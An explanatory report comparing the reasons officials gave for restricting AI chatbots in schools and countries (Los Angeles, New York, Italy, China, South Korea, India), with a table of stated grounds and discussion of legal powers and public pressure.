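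| Measure | Main reasons officials gave | Cheating | False information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles schools, 2022 | Academic honesty | Main reason | Not a stated reason |
| New York schools, 2023 | Learning, safety, accuracy | Not stated | One of the reasons |
| Italy, 2023 | Privacy and children's safety | Not stated | Third of four grounds, for personal data only |
| Grok blocks, 2026 | Sexual images and children's safety | Not stated | Not a stated reason |
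| New York schools, 2026 | Learning and human contact | Not stated | A supporting reason |

Even in schools, cheating is a less prominent concern than might be expected. New York's officials wrote about lost learning both times, as did the campaigners who pressed for the second ban. This may be partly because handing in someone else's work was already against the rules, so a school that only wanted honesty could apply its existing rules. A ban makes more sense for a school that thinks pupils should not have a chatbot do their thinking, even with permission.

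Some national restrictions do target cheating or false information. In June 2025 several leading Chinese chatbots stopped analysing photographs of test questions nationwide to prevent cheating in the national college entrance exam. The restriction lasted only for the exam and left the chatbots' other features available. The month before, China's education ministry had told primary schools that pupils should not use open-ended generative AI on their own. Since 2024 South Korea has banned deepfakes in election campaigns during the 90 days before a vote, which shows that deliberately created false information can lead to a national ban.

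Governments have responded to hallucination with milder measures. In March 2024 the Indian government told companies to get its permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public. Within two weeks it dropped that requirement, but it still told companies to warn users that answers might be wrong. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek in 2025 for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. Italy's data protection authority had already blocked the same chatbot over privacy.

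Legal powers explain some of this difference. A data protection authority can order a company to stop processing data, but it has no power over essays. It could include hallucinations in its case only by treating them as errors in personal data. The type of harm also matters, because a warning may prompt a user to check an answer but does not help a woman shown in a fake sexual image.

Public opinion influenced these decisions mostly through organised groups. New York's 2026 policy page cites feedback from families and a public consultation, and the parents who persuaded city officials to change their position attended meetings and lobbied council members. The Italian order of April 2023 mentions meetings and correspondence with OpenAI but no public consultation.
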